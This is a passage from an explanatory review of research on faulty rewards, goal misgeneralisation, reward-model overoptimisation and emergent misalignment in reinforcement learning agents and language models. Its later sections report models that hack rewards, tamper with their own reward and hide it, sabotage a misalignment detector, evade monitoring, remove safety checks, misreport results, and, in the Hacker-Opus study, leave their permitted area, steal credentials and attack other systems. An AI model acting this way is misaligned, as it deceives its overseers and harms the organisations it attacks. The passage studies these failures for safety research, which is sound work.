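In the epidemic simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions sooner than smaller ones. They kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also counted the political damage of restrictions imposed without visible illness. In the insulin simulator, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Their treatment was more expensive, even though one emergency visit costs $1,350, as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient who cared more about health than money might well prefer it. These two results are therefore failures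 only if one accepts the researchers' choice of true reward, which is much easier to accept in the traffic case.

In Riverraid, more skill could raise the true reward. Pan and colleagues gave a plane a proxy reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, though, earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran.

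Pan and colleagues also varied ability in other ways. Larger networks had not led to a failure under the smoothness fault in Riverraid, but longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. In the traffic experiments, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly the same but reduced the true reward. So a fault that looks harmless when ability increases in one way can still do damage when it increases in another.

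Comparing the two rewards early on would have been a hard way to catch these failures, because the proxy and true rewards often had a strong positive correlation even where optimising the proxy later reduced the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their action probabilities differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector scored a bad policy as more anomalous than an acceptable one 88.9 per cent of the time in a traffic bottleneck but only 45.2 per cent of the time in the epidemic simulator, where guessing would give 50. A policy can evidently do much worse without its individual actions looking very unusual.

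### When the skill survives and the goal does not

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward correct but made the training situations ambiguous. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

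Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin but still reached the end of the level, since it had then kept its skill and pursued another goal. They measured capability failures in the training levels and goal failures in the altered ones, so the two rates come from different sets of runs. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

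In another of their tests, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in a sample of 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. Training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered, so observers can call this a wrong goal only if they know what the designers intended.

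In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of CoinRun levels passable, which let them tell whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply heading right. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The same test showed a mismatch between two parts of the system. Training used two networks with shared lower layers. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them, but the actor went past the wall. An engineer who inferred the system's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, so finding a value estimate inside a network is not enough to identify the goal it acts on.

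In the keys-and-chests task, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a good proxy for reward while keys were scarce, and it offered more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did.

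Sometimes the agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode failing to get them. An observer who didn't know about its habit of collecting keys would probably call this degraded output. A wrong learned goal can produce useless behaviour when the agent also misreads its surroundings.

Later work found that the choice of training levels strongly affects this failure. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The failure was harder to remove in the maze, where agents kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues varied the reward's position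 over quite a large region in one corner.

*CoinRun* (2023) tried a different remedy, letting the agent keep learning in the altered levels without reward information, and reported that it generalised correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returned to keys and chests and classified levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests, so it loses little reward. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys that delay opening the chests. The reward clearly favours one goal over the other only if the training set includes levels of the second kind.

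Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether a failure is goal-directed. They compare how probable a system's path would be if the system were an *agent* heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the system were a *device* following fixed responses to what is directly in front of it. If the reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent explanation, they classify the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

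Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths to the wrong square, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a gap of 15.9 corresponds to a probability ratio of about eight million. For paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route, the device explanation fit slightly better, at 69 against 72. The comparison quantifies the idea that a goal is worth attributing when it predicts behaviour better than a list of responses does. But the paths came from simple rules rather than trained networks, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger settings.

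Developers could detect the CoinRun agent's failure by measuring its training reward in new situations, provided they thought to try the relevant ones, because the agent scored poorly once the coin moved. Checking the training reward could not reveal the boat's failure, since the boat scored highly on it.

### Fluent text from a flipped sign

An accident at OpenAI produced a similar contrast in a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a positive and happy way. The reward model learned from people's choices of the best of four continuations, and GPT-2 then trained against it with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. The reward for a continuation was

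R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the new model's probability of producing the continuation, and ρ is the original model's. Averaged over the new model's outputs, the last part is the KL penalty.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward and produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Ziegler and colleagues introduced the bug while reorganising their code. They explain that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model sought negative text while staying close to natural language. The team had told people to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening.

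Neither account gives the algebra, but the explanation makes sense if the first error negated the whole of R. That alone would give

−r + β log(π/ρ),

which pays the model for text that people disliked and also for text that the original model would hardly ever write. The continuations were 24 tokens long. Suppose the new model always writes one particular string. If the original model gave each token in it a chance of one in a million, the second term is worth about 332β. If each token had a chance of one in ten, it is worth only about 55β. Training would therefore push the model strongly towards improbable strings, which are mostly nonsense.

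Flipping the sign of the penalty as well gives

−r − β log(π/ρ).

The best policy for this reward has probabilities proportional to ρe^(−r/β). It reweights the original model's fluent text towards whatever the reward model scored lowest. If the bug had reversed only r, the reward would have had this form without a second error. The account of two flips works because the first flip alone turned the penalty into a bonus.

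This is a clear example of a consistently wrong reward producing competent bad output. The model used its writing skill to pursue the same unintended end across many openings. But this was a single accidental run, which the team discovered after it had finished, and nobody tested whether the model would find another way to that end if the first were blocked. The bad output also came on the training task itself, so the run is not an example of emergent misalignment, in which bad conduct spreads from a narrow fault to unrelated tasks.

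Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to maximise the score of a classifier that recognises positive Amazon reviews. Without a penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and it gave almost the same string each time it was given the same opening. These strings earned a high score, so they served the training objective, even though a reader would reasonably call them degraded output. Fluency is therefore a rather poor test of whether behaviour serves an end.

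Their summarising models went wrong more mildly, by copying whole sentences from the source. After training on 60,000 comparisons, they did this 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. The team had told the people comparing summaries to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and seeing whether a summary copies the article is a quick way to check its accuracy. People preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones in 96 and 84 per cent of cases respectively, although the researchers thought the human-written ones captured the main point better.

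The copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained directly on human-written summaries. The model had learned a shortcut that people rewarded and that usually led to true statements.

### How far to optimise a learned reward

Training a policy too far from the original model can degrade its output even when the reward has the right sign. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which a policy that over-optimised a learned reward wrote summaries that people judged worse.

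Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people rate every output would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

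They measured the distance from the original model as d = √D_KL and fitted a formula to the true score for each of two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For this method they found

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In these formulas, R is the gain in true score over the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation raises the true score at first, and β describes how strongly error in the reward model reduces that gain.

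Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which results from picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

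Larger reward models gave better results and suffered less from over-optimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their true scores did not peak noticeably earlier. This differs from the traffic simulator, where larger policies found a worse strategy. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given KL distance, and worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues noted that this finding might depend on their training settings.

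The curves show when quality falls, but not what the bad answers have in common. The same decline in score could come from nonsense, needless length, or fluent answers that mislead. Someone has to read the outputs to tell whether the system is steadily pursuing the wrong thing or its output is getting worse in general. The curves also average over outputs, so they can miss the very rare, extreme ones that Kwa and colleagues linked to heavy-tailed errors.

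### Random and incorrect rewards

A reward can also carry no useful information. Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding correct answers by about 29. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

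Shao and colleagues argued that training had made Qwen use a method it already had more often. Before the extra training, Qwen often wrote Python code to work through problems, although it could not run the code, and its answers were more accurate when they included code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference for code over prose to *clipping*, a standard feature of the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change an answer's probability. A random reward doesn't favour code, but they argued that clipping favours answers the model was already likely to give, and the gains from random rewards depended on clipping.

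Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), proposed that memorisation explains part of the gain. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests that it had seen many of the questions in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only accurate rewards consistently improved its performance.

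Both explanations could be true, since a random reward could strengthen both a way of working and the recall of familiar problems. Either way, the improvement came mostly from what the model had already learned. A developer who tested a faulty reward only on Qwen might conclude that it worked well, then find that it did not improve another model.

### Recovering what a reward model taught

Developers who use a learned reward model often don't know which behaviours they are rewarding. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method for identifying them after training. It needs copies of the language model saved at several points during training, and it describes the reward as a weighted combination of objectives in ordinary language.

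Obj-Disco builds a list of objectives one at a time. It finds prompts where the current list explains the reward poorly and shows another language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training. That model proposes new objectives, and the method picks the one that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward. Several language models then check whether they can score answers consistently from the objective's description. The method also checks that scores on the objective follow a predictable trend during training, and discards objectives that fail either check.

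To test the result, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin trained new policies on the recovered objectives and scored them with the original reward. These policies consistently earned more than 90 per cent as much reward as policies trained on the original. This held both when the researchers had set the objectives themselves and when they used publicly available reward models.

The method also found an unwanted objective in a reward model meant to teach helpfulness. In one trial it recovered more specific advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). It found a misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials. A simpler method, which asked a language model for all the objectives at once, found none. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance revealed a misaligned objective in 44.1 per cent of trials.

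So the method still missed the problem in about two trials out of five. The high figure for recovered reward offers limited reassurance, because a harmful objective with a small weight may contribute little to the total score. In human tests, people who saw examples of how answers had changed picked the correct objective from four options only 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

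Knowing what a reward model favours is not enough to predict what the trained model will do in new situations. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the end, so a description based on those levels could fit either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end. Obj-Disco is therefore better suited to finding faults in the reward than to finding wrong goals that a correct reward failed to rule out.

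### Comparing the conditions

A consistent error seems more likely to produce purposeful failure than a noisy one, as Ngo and colleagues predicted. When people rated story continuations for Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, two raters picked the same best option out of four only 38 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Yet 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Disagreement between raters mostly made their preferences harder to learn, whereas the model trained on summaries learned the shortcut that many of its raters shared. Shao and colleagues' random rewards likewise gave the model no new goal, though they strengthened a behaviour it already had.

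Their incorrect rewards don't fit this view well, because the labels were consistently wrong and yet Qwen became better at mathematics. This may be because wrong answers to mathematics problems give a model no simple general rule to follow, unlike "write what people rated lowest". A model may learn a consistent error as a goal only if the error is easy to generalise.

Stronger optimisation made several faults worse, but its effect depended more on what the system became able to do than on how much stronger the optimisation was. Larger neural networks in the traffic experiment learned to stop cars from merging. In Riverraid, by contrast, better flying raised both the proxy and the true score. Gao and colleagues' policies first improved and then got worse as they moved away from the original model. A developer may therefore avoid the damage by stopping early, although an abrupt change like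 the one in the traffic experiment gives little warning of when to stop.

The KL penalty affects how a failure looks more than whether the reward is wrong. It kept GPT-2's text fluent while the reversed reward pushed the content towards the worst material. In another run, without the penalty, a reward for positive reviews led to gibberish. The two runs also used different reward models, so they are not a controlled comparison. A better test would train copies of one model with the same reward model, reversing the score in half of them and removing the penalty from half of each group.

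Prior skill is probably the most important condition for purposeful failure. GPT-2 could already write fluently before the bug, and CoinRun agents had learned to handle thousands of levels. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained in too few settings tend to memorise sequences of actions, which fail when the surroundings change. Diverse training prevents this, but it also lets an agent pursue a wrong goal in new places, unless some training situations separate that goal from the right one.

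## Experiments in which a narrow training fault changes wider conduct

The boat racer and the CoinRun agents went wrong on the task they had trained for, or on a close variant of it. A language model uses the same parameters for thousands of tasks, so a fault in its training for one task could also change how it handles the others. Researchers have produced harmful conduct that spreads in this way, called emergent misalignment, many times since 2025, mostly on purpose. They disagree about whether such a model has learned a goal, adopted a character or picked up a set of loosely related habits.

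### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with replies that contained security weaknesses. The training objective rewarded the model for reproducing those replies. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

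Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the team found the conduct in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the conduct had spread, since the team picked the eight questions.

The most informative control used almost identical vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on that version led to broad misalignment far less often, so the difference seems to come from what the conversation implied about the assistant's intentions.

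Nadaf did not find this difference in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Copies trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for copies trained on the security-course version. The first training update, however, pushed the model slightly harder towards harmful answers when the code lacked an educational purpose. A single researcher tested only one model, and the rates were low, so the result shows only that the control may not work the same way everywhere.

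### What the coherence filter removes

Betley and colleagues had another language model judge the answers. It rated each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence, meaning whether that single answer made sense. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Without the coherence condition, nonsensical answers might have been counted as misaligned.

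Filtering out garbled answers is sensible if the aim is to measure harmful advice, but it leaves out much of what this report calls degraded output. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are garbled, 12 are harmful and 48 are fine. The misalignment rate is 12 per cent. If the tester regenerates each garbled answer until it makes sense, the expected rate rises to 20 per cent. Neither rate shows that garbled answers were over three times as common as harmful ones.

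Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, resampled any answer that was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal. In most experiments they also used a copy of the model saved before more than 5 per cent of its answers were garbled or off-topic, or more than 15 per cent fell into any of the four categories. They reasoned that no developer would use a model that mostly produced nonsense.

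In Wang and colleagues' experiments with human-written data, the cut-off kept them from mistaking a general decline for a change in conduct. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on this data, misalignment and incoherence rose together within five to ten training steps. Below the cut-off, misalignment was under 1 per cent for every dataset. Harmless data had nearly the same effect as faulty data, and they suspected that something was making the model write garbled, provocative text that sometimes sounded malicious.

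In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on secure or insecure code. Before this training, every model scored at least 88 for alignment and at least 96 for coherence.

| Model | Alignment after secure code | Alignment after insecure code | Coherence after secure code | Coherence after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
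| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o stayed fluent and became more harmful. Qwen3 lost about half its coherence after either kind of training, so insecure code did not cause that decline. Qwen3.5 got worse in both ways. Costa and Vicente also trained a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but left it out of the comparison because both versions answered most questions with code. Only 18 of the insecure version's 240 answers could be scored.

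However, a model can behave harmfully while still writing coherent text. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers remained coherent.

### A grader that rewards wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers instead of giving it bad examples to copy. They trained versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. Several of these models became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. None of the models trained with a grader that rewarded good answers became misaligned.

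The same fault could also degrade output. Copies from later in training were more incoherent, so Wang and colleagues reported the last copy whose incoherence was below their cut-off. One run that rewarded wrong health advice collapsed without ever earning a high reward and showed no emergent misalignment. A consistent fault in the reward therefore did not always produce competent bad conduct, and stopping at the cut-off may have made such conduct look more typical than it would have been with longer training.

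In fine-tuning experiments with datasets of 6,000 examples, models trained on health advice became mildly misaligned when 25 per cent of it was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the examples to have a similar effect. These thresholds could be quite different for other kinds of training.

### Features that resemble a character

A language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, including cruel and dishonest ones. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training on bad examples makes the model more likely to write as such a character, or *persona*, on any subject.

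Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They compared these patterns before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their harmful answers. Other patterns were linked to sarcasm. Some of the models trained with the faulty grader mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

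Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in their study of four other models with publicly available parameters, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The web documents most closely connected with these features contained stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did. Perhaps training on stories about villains is not enough, and a model has to learn to give such answers as the assistant.

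Nadaf extracted a small group of persona-related patterns from a model before any harmful training. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random patterns made no difference. When Nadaf added the persona patterns to the original model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This is strong evidence that the patterns affect conduct. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked that learning altogether rather than just preventing the behaviour from spreading.

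*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a different explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a training algorithm can find a broadly misaligned solution more easily than one limited to the training subject. This could be true whether or not the broad solution amounts to a character.

### How stable the conduct is

A model that had adopted one malicious character should behave fairly consistently and describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of faulty data and asking each version 350 questions.

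Every version gave harmful answers to more questions when the researchers judged the worst of ten answers instead of a single one. Some increase is inevitable if answers vary. For example, a model with an independent 20 per cent chance of answering a question harmfully on each attempt has an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten. The increase still shows that the conduct is intermittent, so a tester who asks each question once will miss some of it.

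Weckauff and colleagues gave the models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which they resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though, for 65 to 97 per cent of questions, at least one in ten of their answers was harmful. When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97 per cent of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time if it was highly harmful.

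Costa and Vicente measured stability more directly by having models play 100 characters and rate each of 30 statements about morality ten times, with little randomness in the choice of words. They defined robustness as one divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Robustness fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code, meaning the ratings varied roughly four times as much. But it also fell by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

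The kind of instability differed more. Ratings that varied usually moved by a single point after secure training, but more often by two or more after insecure training. For GPT-4o, repeated ratings of the same statement by the same character differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure training, compared with two cases after secure training and none before fine-tuning. The scale ran from 0 to 5, so these were close to complete reversals.

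The four main models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no errors in 300 simple lookup tasks. Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They found that an ordinary model playing a toxic character rated care and fairness low, while most of the insecure-code models still rated them highly. This counts against the idea that those models had simply switched to playing a villain.

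Sometimes the conduct seems to disappear but returns in particular circumstances. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting the bad data or later fine-tuning on harmless data could hide misalignment from general tests, yet the model still misbehaved when a prompt resembled its original training. Wang and colleagues reduced the measured misalignment of an insecure-code model to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code, but on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

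### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Insecure code and bad advice are artificial training targets, whereas reward hacking can arise in ordinary training whenever a model can earn points by exploiting a flaw in a task. In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave a model a series of tasks with growing opportunities to cheat. The most serious was *reward tampering*, in which a model interferes with how its own reward is calculated. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, report that the model did this in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 728, and tried to hide it in seven of those 45. Minor cheating could lead to more serious cheating, but it rarely did, even in a setting built to encourage it.

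Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tasks because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. It scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment, but on other tests it was more likely than an honestly trained version to claim results that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a task.

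In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic reported giving a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then training it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat, and its conduct also became worse outside those tasks. Ozer and colleagues note that it attempted sabotage 12 per cent of the time in one evaluation based on safety research. In a case described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers asked the model for help with code for the study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

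After further training on human preferences, the model appeared aligned in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would probably have missed the fault.

Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the most blatant misalignment almost disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, resembles the security-course control because in both, the model learns a similar action but the surrounding text makes it legitimate.

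*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found much the same in a separate set of training runs. Misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to hack. Models that hacked under an inoculation prompt scored about as well as those that never hacked. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents that taught that hacking was compatible with good conduct. The model endorsed this view even when questioners argued against it, but the training did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a model's stated view of hacking is a poor guide to what it will learn from hacking.

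### A model that seeks reward

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent and detect cheating. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus.

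In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus left its permitted area, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. Some of the simulations copied recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. In one simulation, the model found notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then attacked it. In other tests it tampered with its reward function, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. The model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

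In these cases, the model's written reasoning showed strong concern with satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Where there was no clear grader, or no misconduct that would earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the single task it was working on.

Unlike the earlier Anthropic study, this one found no research sabotage. Learning to cheat therefore does not always lead to the same wider conduct. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two studies trained different models in different ways.

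### A goal, a character or a bundle of habits

A learned goal is the best explanation of Hacker-Opus's behaviour. Stealing credentials, evading a monitor and pleasing a grader with dangerous advice are very different actions, but all could raise the score. The model also persisted through long sequences of steps and mostly behaved well when misconduct would not raise its score. This fits the definition of purposeful behaviour fairly closely, though the goal seems not to have extended beyond the current task. A clearer test would offer the model a harmful action that lowers its score. If its goal is reward, it should decline, but a model with a general tendency to break rules might accept.

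The insecure-code models are harder to explain this way. Praising a dictator does not help produce insecure code, and the experiments did not show these models working around obstacles towards any single end. The idea that the models adopted a character better explains why their conduct changed so broadly and why persona features strengthen or suppress it. It also explains why describing the code as educational, or cheating as permitted, can matter so much. If the model treats its training examples as evidence about what sort of assistant it is, an innocent reason for the same act changes that evidence.

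But we would not expect a single malicious character to insist that it is aligned, reject its own harmful answers and rate fairness highly. Those results are easier to explain if training strengthened several habits to different degrees. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the type of misconduct depended on the training data. For example, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

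Habits tied to particular settings would also explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in conversation but badly in programming. They may even explain part of the success of inoculation prompting, because a model could learn to misbehave only when its instructions resemble those used in training, and then pass any test that uses different instructions. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of hidden misalignment after inoculation too.

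The habits account does not explain as well why one internal feature can change conduct across so many subjects. The most likely explanation of the insecure-code models is therefore a mixture of accounts, in which training strengthens traits that usually occur together but do not form a stable character. Such a model can produce fluent, harmful output without pursuing a goal.

### What constructed models show about ordinary ones

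These experiments show that certain training faults can cause broad misconduct. Qi and colleagues compared their model with an earlier copy, and the comparison is good evidence that the additional training made the model willing to attack other systems. They tentatively concluded that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents. This is reasonable, but it does not establish the cause of any particular incident. When Anthropic examined incidents involving its own models, it could not identify a single root cause.

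The rates in these experiments are even harder to apply to ordinary models. Qi and colleagues selected flawed environments, which developers normally try to remove. Wang and colleagues needed a substantial share of bad examples to produce misalignment, and neither they nor Vetter and colleagues could reliably produce it with human-written text. An ordinary model's training may have included the same kinds of fault, but in much smaller amounts and mixed with a great deal of sound training.

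A clean result on an alignment evaluation is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect Hacker-Opus's misalignment with normal alignment evaluations, and Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of the severe misalignment behind the company's own incidents. A more useful experiment for judging ordinary models would train several copies of a model with different proportions of exploitable environments, from almost none to nearly all, and test each copy with and without a visible grader.

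## Measuring whether models' errors are consistent or random

The experiments on faulty rewards and narrow fine-tuning began with a known fault, but researchers can also start from the mistakes of ordinary models. A model that competently pursues the wrong thing should make much the same mistake each time it attempts the same task, whereas aimless mistakes should differ from run to run. In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues used this idea to measure the errors of several language models. They concluded that very capable systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue an unintended goal consistently. Their finding about long tasks is fairly solid, but their conclusion about goals is much less so.

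### The survey behind the idea

The measurement grew out of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, which proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that people change their goals and undermine themselves. Unexpected behaviour in language models usually came from a detail such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed, and almost never from a clear alternative goal. He also expected complex systems to be harder to hold to one goal than simple ones.

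To test the idea, he recruited 14 volunteers, one of whom filled two roles. Four listed machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent among living creatures, among institutions and among machine learning models. The raters also ranked the models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

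Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and suggested that crows may actually be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people rank them lower because they understand fewer of a crow's actions. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* added that Sohl-Dickstein's question treated having one simple goal and not undermining oneself as the same thing. A system with a complicated goal could look unfocused to a rater and still pursue that goal efficiently.

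### Bias, variance and their ratio

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters with a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers vary around that average. At an error-incoherence of 0, the model gives the same answer every time, so it always makes the same error. At 1, its average answer is right and all the error comes from variance.

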